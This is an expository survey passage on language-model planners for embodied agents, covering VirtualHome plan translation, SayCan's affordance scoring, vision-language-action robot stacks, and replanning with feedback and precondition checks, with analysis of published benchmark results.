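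The human plans give a rough idea of how much the restriction to VirtualHome's vocabulary lowers approval rates. Crowd workers wrote them in a graphical interface that allowed only the simulator's actions, and judges approved 70.1%. The approval rate was 7.8 points higher for GPT-3's free-text plans and 3.9 points lower for its translated plans. The restriction would explain about two-thirds of GPT-3's drop after translation if the human plans were as good as the vocabulary permits, but they probably aren't. For example, the sample human plan for "Brush teeth" ends with the toothpaste and toothbrush in hand. The restriction explains less of Codex's drop, because its translated plans scored 15 points below the human plans, which were written under the same restriction.

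### How far to trust the ratings

The judges saw only the name of the task and a list of steps in English, and did not watch the plan run. They were told to decide whether the steps could complete the task in "any reasonable scenario" and to go with their first intuition. The plans came in random order, without the name of the method that produced them. This is a sound test of whether a plan reads sensibly, but a judge who fills in missing steps without noticing will approve a plan that could not work. Huang and colleagues saw this happen with smaller models. One plan for "Go to sleep" consisted only of "Go to bed", which restates the task, and they concluded that such plans had inflated the scores.

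The standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary with a different set of judges, are large. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they rely on it. The drop is 11.7 points for GPT-3 and 10.0 for Codex, and the standard errors of these differences are about 10.6 and 8.0 if the two sets of ratings are independent, so neither drop is conclusive alone. If the same ten people rated both versions, comparing them judge by judge could give a more precise estimate. The drop is probably real, since it appears in both models and the sample plans contain the faults that would cause it, but its size is uncertain. Plain GPT-3's lead over the crowd workers is less than one standard error, so the evidence that it surpassed them is weak. The gain in executability is far too large for chance to explain.

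The choice of settings also affects the trade-off. Huang and colleagues picked each method's reported run by executability and overlap, not by ratings. With an OpenAI model, the full method had three times as many combinations of settings as the baseline, because the stopping threshold does not apply to the baseline. A larger search raises the best score a little, though not by 65 points. The choice of settings has a bigger effect on correctness, since a run with slightly lower executability might have preserved more of it. The published numbers show only one possible trade-off, chosen to favor the measure that improved.

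### What the planner cannot know

Huang and colleagues name four limits, starting with the drop in correctness. They also had to report two measures because they knew of no single computable measure for such open-ended tasks. The method covers only mid-level steps, not motor control.

The fourth limit, that the planner cannot observe the household, had the greatest consequences for later work. The 88 tasks could be planned without observation, since every plan that crowd workers had written from imagination ran. Observation would matter more in a task that depends on which cupboard holds the juice.

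### Newer models in VirtualHome

GPT-3 and Codex date from 2020 and 2021. Most newer studies use tasks with a defined end state, such as a pudding and a juice on the coffee table, so the simulator can check whether a plan both runs and reaches that state. This excludes open-ended tasks such as "Entertain".

In *ReAcTree*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) reran the planner of Huang and colleagues with seven newer open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the planner completed 0% or 1% of 100 VirtualHome tasks in which the agent had to find the objects first. Better models did not make up for the missing information, because a kitchen may have several tables and counters, and a plan written in advance cannot specify which of them holds the object. Agents that used the same models with ReAct, a method that provides an observation after each action, completed 6% to 33%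 of the tasks.

Supplying the information helps a great deal. In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of planner a full description of the home and had GPT-4.1-series models reason before answering. The planner completed 75.5% of tasks in the main group, 73.4% of tasks of unfamiliar types, and 46.0% in a group that tended to involve more objects. A ReAct agent with the same model but only a partial view completed 55.2%, 53.7% and 21.7%. The gap between the planner's results and those of Choi and colleagues is very large, but the tasks differ, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scene.

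A complete description can also give a model too much information. *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined complete descriptions with indirect requests. In the opening example, a grandmother mentions that rain is coming into her office and asks for her cup and table, and the agent has to work out that the window needs closing. In VirtualHome, GPT-5 completed 45.5% of tasks that required only the right end state and 26.0% of those that also required the right order. These figures rose to 73.5% and 46.0% when a program first had GPT-5 pick out the relevant objects and state the goals, then used fixed routines to carry them out.

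Long tasks remain hard even when models see a new image after every step. In *CausGround* (2026), three Qwen3.5 models planned from images, one action at a time. On average they completed 48% of the tasks that needed 3 to 6 actions, 16% of those that needed 7 to 10, and 11% of those that needed 11 to 22. In one failure, a model identified the right chair but repeatedly tried to sit on it without first walking to it. Across all lengths, success rose from 24.9% to 53.3% when the models also received a list, learned from earlier interactions, of what each action requires and what it changes.

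For weaker models, producing a plan that runs is still the main obstacle. In *Structured Self-Consistency*, Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) separately measured how often plans ran to the end and how often they reached the goal, using 338 VirtualHome tasks with formal goals. Of the plans by Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, 37.4% ran to the end and 32.5% reached the goal, so nearly nine in ten of the plans that ran also reached the goal.

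The clearest evidence that a plan can be made executable without becoming less correct comes from *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026). Its 200 tasks involve putting objects in a dishwasher, microwave or fridge, or preparing food. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acting directly from images, completed 91.0%. In another test, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model planned from a record of the relevant facts about the home. It succeeded on 61.0% of tasks when it could write any action, and on 98.5% when constrained decoding limited it to actions whose preconditions held at that point in the plan.

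Unlike translation, this constraint changes the list of permitted steps as the plan proceeds. "Grab milk" is always on translation's list of 47,522 steps, but this constraint permits it only after the fridge is open. The constraint needs a formal model of what every action requires and changes, and a correct record of where things are. It cannot rule out valid actions that don't advance the task. Those actions did little harm in these short tasks but more in ALFWorld, where the same constraint scored only 32.3%.

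## Choosing only steps the agent can carry out

Albinhassan and colleagues' constraint on their planner requires written preconditions and a correct record of the home, and a robot in a real kitchen has neither. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses estimates instead of rules. Its method, SayCan, runs on a robot that already has a set of skills. A language model rates how well each skill suits the instruction, an affordance function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current situation, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product of these two scores.

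### Scoring a list of skills

Every skill consists of a policy that moves the robot, a short name such as "pick up the sponge", and an affordance function. The prompt is a dialogue in which a person asks how the robot would do something and the robot answers with a numbered list of skill names. It contains 17 solved examples, followed by the new instruction. The program then repeats four steps:

1. The language model computes the probability of each skill's name as the next item on the list.
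2. The affordance functions give the chance that each skill would succeed now.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill and picks the highest product.
4. The robot carries out that skill, and the program adds its name to the answer. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

Huang and colleagues' method had to translate free text, but here the language model only rates names on the list, so that step isn't needed. The robot also carries out each step before the next is chosen, so the scores for the second step depend on where the robot is after the first.

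### Why the two scores multiply

The planner needs the chance that starting a given skill now will move the task forward. A skill either succeeds or fails, so this chance has two parts:

P(progress) = P(progress if the skill succeeds) × P(success) + P(progress if it fails) × P(failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second part. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with the probability that the language model gives to its name. That leaves

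P(progress) ∝ P(name | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | present state)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", which is enough for finding the largest value.

Both assumptions are rough. A robot that knocks a can off the counter while reaching for it has made things worse, but the formula treats this the same as a harmless miss. The language model's number is the probability of a phrase in a text, which only approximates the chance that the step is useful. Longer skill names get lower probabilities, and Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling or a wrong "a" or "an" in a skill's name could also distort the number.

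### Why a value function can serve as a probability

Reinforcement learning supplies the second factor. Suppose a skill earns a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds and no other reward, and the discount factor is 1. An attempt's total reward is then 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A value function estimates the average total reward over many attempts from the same situation. If the skill succeeds with probability p, that average is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

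Discounting would spoil this because the planner could not distinguish a slow skill from an unreliable one. With γ = 0.99, a grasp that always succeeds but takes 15 steps has a value of 0.86, about the same as an almost instant grasp that fails one time in seven.

Ahn and colleagues learned these values by temporal-difference learning. After each movement, training shifts the estimate for the previous moment towards the estimate for the new one. At the end of the attempt, it shifts the last estimate towards 1 or 0. Over many attempts, the outcomes influence the estimates for earlier and earlier moments, until the network can predict from the first camera image whether a grasp is likely to work.

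### Fetching an apple that is out of sight

Suppose a person asks for an apple and there is none in view. The numbers below are invented.

| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the apple" | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "find an apple" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "done" | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The language model alone would choose "pick up the apple", and the robot would grasp at nothing. Multiplying the language model's score by the affordance favours "find an apple" by nine to one. Once the robot is in front of the apple, the affordance of "pick up the apple" might rise to 0.8. If the language model then scores that skill at 0.9, the product is 0.72. SayCan also rules out repeating a skill that has already had its effect, so "find an apple" is no longer an option.

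The affordance only has to be accurate enough to rank the right step first. In the first round, "find an apple" is chosen as long as the affordance of picking up stays below 0.45. If the network mistook a tomato for an apple and returned 0.5, the robot would reach for the tomato.

### Where the numbers came from

The robot was a wheeled machine with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. Ahn and colleagues trained its movements and its value functions in different ways. They trained its picking policy by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy the movements of people steering the robot. Operators with virtual-reality controllers recorded 68,000 demonstrations on ten robots over 11 months. The researchers also ran learned policies for 276,000 episodes and added the 12,000 successful ones to the training data. At that stage, policies trained by imitation succeeded more often than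 those trained by reinforcement learning, so the researchers used them to control the arm.

But imitation doesn't produce an estimate of success. The network learns which movement a person would make next, and its training data contain no failures. Reinforcement learning learns from both successes and failures. Ahn and colleagues did this training in a simulator, where failed grasps have little consequence, and made the simulated images look more realistic. Training took about 100 hours on 16 of Google's AI chips, with 3,000 processors collecting episodes and another 3,000 computing the targets for the updates.

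The value function therefore estimates whether the policy trained in simulation could pick up the apple, although a different policy moves the arm. The estimate is still useful, because both policies fail when there is no apple, but it isn't the probability in the derivation. The values also needed rescaling. The learned values for picking were about 0.2 when a grasp was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so the researchers subtracted 0.2, divided by 0.3 and clipped the result to between 0 and 1. In the apple example, an affordance of 0.05 corresponds to a raw value of 0.215, and the 0.45 that would reverse the choice corresponds to 0.335.

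Only picking used a learned value function in the main experiments. Placing had a fixed affordance of 1.0, on the grounds that a language model can work out that placing comes after picking up. "Done" had an affordance of 0.1, so that the robot would stop if nothing else was possible. For navigation, Ahn and colleagues used the distance to the target, but their printed formula leaves out the distance and always equals 1. If they meant the affordance to fall evenly from 1 at zero metres to 0 at 100 metres, a counter 10 metres away would score 0.9, and navigation would be rated nearly certain to succeed anywhere in an office kitchen.

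The learned part can therefore be small, which helps people who don't have many robots. In their open-source tabletop version, Ahn and colleagues used an object detector instead of a value function, and it only checks whether the named object is there. In DoorKey, a few lines of code can score "unlock the door" as 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't. Scoring DoorKey's single moves this way would add much less, because turning left always succeeds, whether or not it helps.

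### The test on 101 instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan in a real office kitchen and in a mock-up of it, where the robot had learned its skills. The language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. The 101 instructions involved 15 objects and five places. Three people judged whether the chosen skills could accomplish each instruction, and three watched the robot to judge whether it succeeded. In each group, two of the three had to agree.

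In the training kitchen, SayCan planned 84% of the instructions correctly and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and carried out 60%, though the results by type of instruction add up to slightly less, 79% and 58%. Planning was nearly as accurate in the real kitchen, so most of the drop in completed instructions came from the robot's skills. If every successful run followed a correct plan, the robot completed 88% of its correct plans in the training kitchen and 74% in the real one.

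Two comparisons remove the affordances. In one, the robot takes the skill that the language model rates highest. In the other, the model writes free text and a sentence encoder maps each step to the nearest skill. Ahn and colleagues describe this as roughly the method of Huang and colleagues. The table gives the share of correct plans in the training kitchen.

| Kind of instruction | Number | SayCan | Language model's rating only | Free text mapped to skills |
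|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Vague object ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Vague action ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Depends on the current state | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Requests from the public | 15 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
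| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

The effect of the affordances is clearest in the state-dependent group. Four of its instructions use the same words to tell the robot to put the coke can down on the far counter, but the robot starts in a different situation each time. In one it stands with the person who asked, and in another it is already at the far counter with the can in its gripper and only has to let go. A language model that receives only the instruction will give the same answer in all four cases. The group is small, though, and the percentages stand for 7, 2 and 4 correct plans out of 11.

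Over all the instructions, adding affordances to the language model's rating raises planning success by 17 points. This is about 2.9 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 10-point lead over free text is weaker evidence, at about 1.8 standard errors. Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that affordances nearly double performance. In these results, affordances roughly halve planning errors compared with the language model's rating alone, from 33% to 16%.

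The language model was just as necessary. When the imitation-trained policy received the full instruction directly, the robot completed none of the 101 instructions. When the instruction was replaced with the most similar command from the policy's training, the robot completed 9%, all of them single-skill requests. The quality of the language model also mattered. With FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, SayCan planned 70% of the instructions correctly and carried out 61%.

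However, a larger model doesn't make up for missing information about the state. In the free-text version, PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters planned 38%, 72% and 74% of all instructions correctly, but only 27%, 27% and 36% of the state-dependent ones.

### Where the check falls short

The language model caused 65% of the errors and the affordances 35%. Failures on long tasks were mostly due to the model ending the plan early, for instance after the robot had brought one of two objects. The low affordance of "done" helps prevent this, because "done" beats a skill that is certain to succeed only if the language model rates "done" more than ten times as likely. Ahn and colleagues show a run in which this kept the robot going after it had delivered the first of two drinks, but in other runs the model rated "done" too highly for this to work.

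The examples in the prompt also affect when a plan ends. In a text-only test on 50 instructions, PaLM without examples planned 52% correctly if the researchers ignored whether it stopped, and 10% if the plan had to end with "done". With four examples, the figures were 84% and 82%. The model also had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack other than an apple. Asking it to write a sentence of explanation before rating the skills helped in the cases Ahn and colleagues tried.

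Misjudged affordances caused most of the failures on state-dependent instructions. A skill can also fail despite having a high value. If the gripper misses the apple, the program still adds "pick up the apple" to the list of finished steps, and since placing always scores 1.0, the affordances don't discourage the robot from trying to place an apple it isn't holding. Picking will still have a high value at the next step, but that may not outweigh the false record in the text. Inner Monologue, a follow-up system, gives the language model reports of what happened.

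The check also looks only one step ahead. Suppose the robot has to put a bag of chips into a closed drawer. Both "pick up the chips" and "open the drawer" would succeed immediately, so both have high affordances. But the robot has one arm and cannot open the drawer while holding the chips. The product has no term for this, so the language model has to supply the right order. For drawer tasks, Ahn and colleagues added to the prompt three solved examples that show the order. A value function for the whole task could account for the one-arm constraint, but it would require training on whole tasks, which SayCan is designed to avoid.

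Finally, the robot can only carry out the skills on its list. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills, but left many out of the main test because they were unreliable or seldom useful in longer tasks. To add a skill, the planner needs only its name, an affordance and an example or two, but making the skill work is harder. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but carried out only 33% of them, mainly because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it completely.

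SayCan also assumes that the location of every object is known, so "find an apple" drives the robot to stored coordinates. It therefore does not address how to find the juice when it could be in any of several cupboards.

### Planner and skills in the robots of 2025 and 2026

Many current robots still have a planner and a separate layer that moves the body, but the lower layer has changed. SayCan's picking policy was a single network that took a camera image and the name of a skill. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends this idea by taking images and a written instruction in ordinary language and outputting movement commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on robot recordings that pair each instruction with the movements that carried it out.

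Google DeepMind's RT-2 established this design in 2023. It rounds each dimension of the gripper's movement to one of 256 values and writes these values as tokens, so the network generates movement the same way it generates text. Other VLAs, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, output continuous movement at up to 50 commands a second.

A VLA can carry out "put the cup on the shelf" without help, but a planner still helps with tasks that have many steps. In the Gemini Robotics 1.5 system (Google DeepMind, 2025), a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") gives the VLA a natural-language instruction for each step. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* lists a robot's own control interface, a specialised grasping model and a VLA among the tools this planner can call.

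This design uses neither of SayCan's two scores in its original form. The planner writes its instructions freely, so it has no fixed list of names to score, and the VLA doesn't return a probability of success for each candidate. Instead, the reasoning model must infer from the camera images what is possible. According to Google, ER 1.5 is better than before at refusing plans that break physical limits, such as lifting more than the robot can carry. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that includes a test of whether a planner can predict if a task is possible. SayCan's affordance functions made this prediction. A general model can make it for objects and requests that nobody anticipated, but the builder no longer has a separate number to inspect when the robot makes a bad choice.

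The July 2026 planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to Parada. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, found that it did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, with each of three lower layers: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person steering the robot remotely. The test with a person comes closest to SayCan's planning score, because a person makes few of the movement errors that would otherwise hide the quality of the plan.

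ER 2 is less reliable at judging how far along a task is. Given a video frame, it placed the task in the right one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was better at identifying when a particular event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

Robots still perform some skills much less reliably than others. Google DeepMind's own charts for its July VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, show the humanoid robot Apollo succeeding at one kind of whole-body pick-up 68.4% of the time, as Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports. Google DeepMind evaluated the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed on November 10, on more than 200 tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 lists some of the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).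 Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. SayCan treated single actions of this kind as one entry each on its list, so a planner that relied on the sweeping skill would still fail about half the time.

The strongest figure, a 96% success rate, comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 robots there picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. ER tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that the project is a proof of concept and that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how fast the robots worked.

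It is also unclear whether 96% refers to single parts or to complete containers. If it refers to parts and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake about two times in three. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apollo's maker Apptronik, said performance fell only slightly on the real production line. SayCan lost 14 points when it moved to a real kitchen, but it was tested there on 101 varied requests, while the factory robots had one task and several weeks of additional training.

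The split between planner and skills is also becoming optional. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, describes three ways a planner can move a robot. The planner can call skills, as in SayCan, write a program that combines several actions, or send movement targets directly to the robot's controller. A single system may use all three within one task. In each case, a fast control loop below the planner keeps the body stable, because a reasoning model is too slow to balance a humanoid.

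The Galbot Team had GPT-6 Astra output numerical robot commands directly. Such systems are still hard to compare. On RoboDojo, for example, evaluations of Astra differed in how much task knowledge they supplied and how many actions they allowed.

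## Checking plans and replanning after failure

SayCan's value functions check a skill before the robot starts it, but the language model never learns whether the skill worked. The household planner of Huang and colleagues gets even less information, because it writes the whole plan before the character moves. Suppose a planner of this kind writes four steps for the 8×8 DoorKey game:

1. Find the door
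2. Go to the door
3. Unlock the door
4. Go to the goal

The agent completes the first two steps, but it has not picked up the key. At step 3 it faces the door and chooses "toggle", but the door stays locked. The game gives no reward and no error message. A program that continues with the plan will send the agent towards a goal it cannot reach.

There are four ways to prevent or recover from failed steps. The program can report the failure to the model and ask for another step. It can keep a running description of the scene and of each step's result in the prompt. It can check an action's preconditions (the conditions that must hold for the action to work) before trying it. Or it can have the language model write only a formal description of the problem, and use a classical planner, a conventional search program, to find a sequence of actions from that description.

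### Telling the model what failed

Raman, Cohen and colleagues, in *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*, added error messages to the household planner in November 2022. Whenever VirtualHome rejects a step, their program adds a message to the prompt, followed by the words "A correct step would be to", and the planning model continues from there. They compared three messages. In the DoorKey case these would be:

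- "Task failed"
- "I cannot unlock the door"
- "I cannot unlock the door because I am not holding the key"

Only the message that gives a cause requires knowledge of the game's rules. A program can detect that the door hasn't changed by comparing two observations, but it can identify the missing key as the cause only if someone has written down that unlocking requires a key. VirtualHome already reports such causes, for example that the character's hands are full, the character is too far away, or the object is inside something closed.

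In one example, the model plans to put groceries in the fridge while the character isn't holding any. After an error message, the model has the character walk to the groceries and grab them, then proposes putting them in a folder. After a second error message, it chooses the pantry instead. The corrected plan runs, but the groceries don't end up in the fridge.

Repeated attempts alone make more plans runnable, so Raman and colleagues included a control that gives no error message and tries the next-best admissible steps until one works. They used the same 88 tasks and seven homes as the original study.

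| Response to a failed step | Plans that ran | Judged correct | Judged correct on the steps that ran | Corrections per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original method) | 78.4% | 46.1% | 36.1% | – |
| Try the next-best step | 96.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 4.08 |
| Report a failure | 96.3% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 0.50 |
| Name the failed action | 96.5% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 0.53 |
| Name the action and the cause | 98.9% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 0.29 |

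Extra attempts alone explain nearly all of the gain in executability. Telling the model the cause of the error raises correctness by 13 points over blind retries. The benefit over the original method is less certain. Overall correctness fell by 4 points, while correctness on the steps that ran rose by 5.7 points, or five of the 88 tasks, which could be chance. Four experimenters judged these plans, so the scores are not comparable with the crowd workers' ratings in the original study.

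### A running description of the scene

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses a fuller form of feedback than the household study, adding new information to the prompt after every step, whether or not the step failed. The model continues a growing log of instructions, actions and observations, and its weights stay frozen.

The log can contain feedback from several sources. A success detector reports whether the last skill worked. An object recogniser lists what is in view, and in one version a program also lists the subgoals achieved so far. A person can also answer questions the model generates. In the DoorKey case, the log after step 3 would record that unlocking failed and that the agent is holding nothing and facing a locked door. This makes it easy to infer that the agent needs the key, even though no message mentions it.

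Detecting failed steps is valuable because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has six steps and a robot succeeds at each one 80% of the time. Without retries, it finishes the task 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time. If it notices every failure and tries once more, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 78% of the time. If the detector mistakes one failure in ten for a success, the whole task succeeds 71% of the time.

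Huang, Xia and colleagues tested the idea in three settings:

- **Simulated table.** A robot arm moved blocks and bowls, and the researchers added noise to its camera and movements. Averaged over eight tasks, success was 38% when the model received only a list of objects, 43% with success reports as well, and 51% with the list of achieved subgoals instead of success reports.
- **Real table.** An arm finished a stack of blocks or sorted food from condiments, with noise added to its movements. A planner that saw the list of objects once, at the start, succeeded in 20% of 20 runs. Updating the list after each step raised this to 45%, success reports alone to 40%, and both together to 90%.
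- **Office kitchen.** SayCan completed 30.8% of its attempts, SayCan with success reports 48.7%, and SayCan with success reports and object lists 60.4%.

In the kitchen, the researchers deliberately made skills fail in some runs. In those runs, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks or the tasks that combined moving around with handling objects. Adding both kinds of feedback raised completion to 44.4% on the drawer tasks and 75% on the combined tasks. Some of these figures seem to come from only eight or nine runs, judging by percentages such as 12.5% and 44.4%.

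The results also depend on accurate feedback. People or scripts supplied the scene descriptions in the simulated table and the kitchen, while the real table used an automatic recogniser. A detector that misses a success causes a needless retry, and one that misses a failure leaves a false record in the log. The model sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that weren't there.

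### Checking preconditions before acting

If the model chooses "unlock" while the agent has no key, a program can reject the action before the agent takes it and tell the model why. The program has to track what the agent is holding, and if it also remembers where the key was, it can tell the model where to look. This check helps very little in DoorKey, where a wasted step lowers the final reward by 0.9 ÷ 640, or about 0.0014, but on a robot, a wrong action can break something.

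Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, used a weaker version that puts the rules in the prompt but doesn't block any action. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores in which a failed action often produces only the message "Nothing happens". A program tracks the agent's location, what it is holding, which containers are open and where it last saw each object. The program also supplies written rules, such as that the agent must be at the microwave and holding an object to heat it.

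With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, success on 134 unfamiliar tasks rose from 35.8% to 50.7% when the prompt included the rules. Adding a memory of past attempts, filtered to suit the current situation, raised the success rate to 59.7%. Stronger models gained less because they started higher. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 86.6% to 98.5% with the full system.

A language model may not follow the rules in its prompt, but a program that blocks invalid actions guarantees that the agent never attempts them, provided that the rules and the tracked state are correct. Like Albinhassan and colleagues' constraint, the program still allows valid actions that achieve nothing.

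### When extra information does not help

More feedback can also make a planner worse. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) had two small models play MiniGrid mazes without keys or doors, choosing one action at a time. They began with a prompt that described the task and the current state, then added more information in stages. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal within 100 steps, over 100 episodes.

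| Information in the prompt | 5×5 grid | 16×16 grid | 9×9 grid with a dividing wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and current state | 98% | 98% | 31% |
| + instruction to reason step by step | 98% | 94% | 36% |
| + results of earlier actions | 96% | 64% | 22% |
| + reward for each action | 93% | 63% | 18% |
| + total reward so far | 95% | 79% | 30% |
| + the model's summary of its own strategy | 33% | 0% | 0% |
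| Random actions, for comparison | 44% | 11% | 6% |

A PPO agent trained on each maze succeeded every time. Success did not decline steadily, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the other small model, was more erratic. On the 5×5 grid, its success rate fell from 92% to 0% when the prompt included the results of earlier actions, and rose to 63% when it also included rewards. Yang and colleagues suggest that the additional text draws the model's attention away from relevant information. The models were tiny by 2025 standards, so the result mainly matters for people running planners on small local models. The type of feedback may also matter, because the model has to work out what went wrong from a list of past moves and rewards, whereas Raman and colleagues' best message identified the missing condition.

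Yuan and colleagues found a similar problem with memory. Without rules or a working filter for conflicting advice, memories of past attempts raised success at placing objects from 33.3% to 70.8% but cut success at examining objects from 55.6% (10 of 18 tasks) to 11.1% (2 of 18).

Larger models can also fail when a program gives them only valid moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3×3 board until they are in order. An ordinary search program can solve it easily, because it has only 181,440 solvable positions and each can be solved in at most 31 moves. They gave 50 puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and did not let the models write code.

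GPT-5-Thinking did best on the first attempt, solving 30% of puzzles when the prompt showed examples of a search procedure. The researchers then allowed up to three more attempts from the last valid position, with a message about the error and the length of the shortest solution. Success rose to 68%, but solved puzzles took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 21 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%, which both reached with extra attempts and no feedback.

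In the final experiment, a program listed the valid moves and the model picked one per call, for up to 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually reached the move limit instead, and its roughly 47 valid moves brought the tiles a total of only about six squares closer to their places.

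This test was harsh because a run ended as soon as a position recurred, but the model had no record of the positions it had visited. The prompt included only the previous move. The model also chose one move per call, so it couldn't work out a whole solution and follow it. The experiment shows that a validity check doesn't replace a search, but it leaves open how well these models would do with a list of valid moves and a full history.

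### The October 2026 test of planning claims

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, examined whether elaborate prompts and agent designs make models better planners. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten in each of five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning network traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds. A hidden formal model of each task determines whether each action is possible and whether the goal is reached. Forty tasks are solvable and ten are not. The shortest solution takes 2 to 29 actions in 35 of the solvable tasks and 39 to 63 in the other five, which are all delivery tasks.

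The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers deliberately chose models without training in long reasoning, because the prompting methods were invented for such models. Much stronger models existed, including GPT-5, which the researchers used to write the task descriptions but did not test as a planner.

In the offline tests, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online tests, it acted one step at a time and could query the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. The table shows success on the solvable tasks and the average number of tokens per attempt.

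| Method | Tokens (thousands) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Offline* | | | | | |
| Ask directly | 1.5 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Chain of thought: reason in writing first | 4.3 | 77.5% | 27.5% | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve: list subgoals first | 2.9 | 75.0% | 17.5% | 65.0% | 22.5% |
| Step-Back: list constraints first | 3.0 | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
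| Self-Refine: draft, check for formal errors, redraft | 7.1 | 57.5% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| Tree of Thoughts: extend the best-rated partial plans | 32.3 | 42.5% | 17.5% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| *Online* | | | | | |
| ReAct: alternate reasoning and acting | 25.6 | 40.0% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Reflexion: ReAct plus lessons from malformed calls | 28.7 | 35.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Critic: ReAct plus a second call that reviews each action | 45.1 | 35.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 10.0% |

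The choice of model mattered more than the method. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct question, and Critic about 30 times as many, but both had lower average success. Chain of thought looks helpful for three of the models, but with only 40 tasks, no difference from the direct question was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Ignored preconditions caused most failures. Depending on the method, 46% to 64% of offline plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, as did 89% of the failed plans. During online planning, impossible actions ended about two-thirds of attempts. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the prompt advised them to check when unsure.

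The online agents did worse than the offline planners, even though they could get the same information with four queries, then write a plan and carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. The critic couldn't help much because it was the same model reading the same history and had no way to query the state.

The models also recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Of the 22 offline successes, 13 came from one task, in which a robot had no usable gripper. The models declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

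Each online attempt ended at the first impossible action, so the test did not measure recovery from failure. The researchers recommend a validator that would block impossible actions and return error messages instead, but they leave open whether the agents would then recover.

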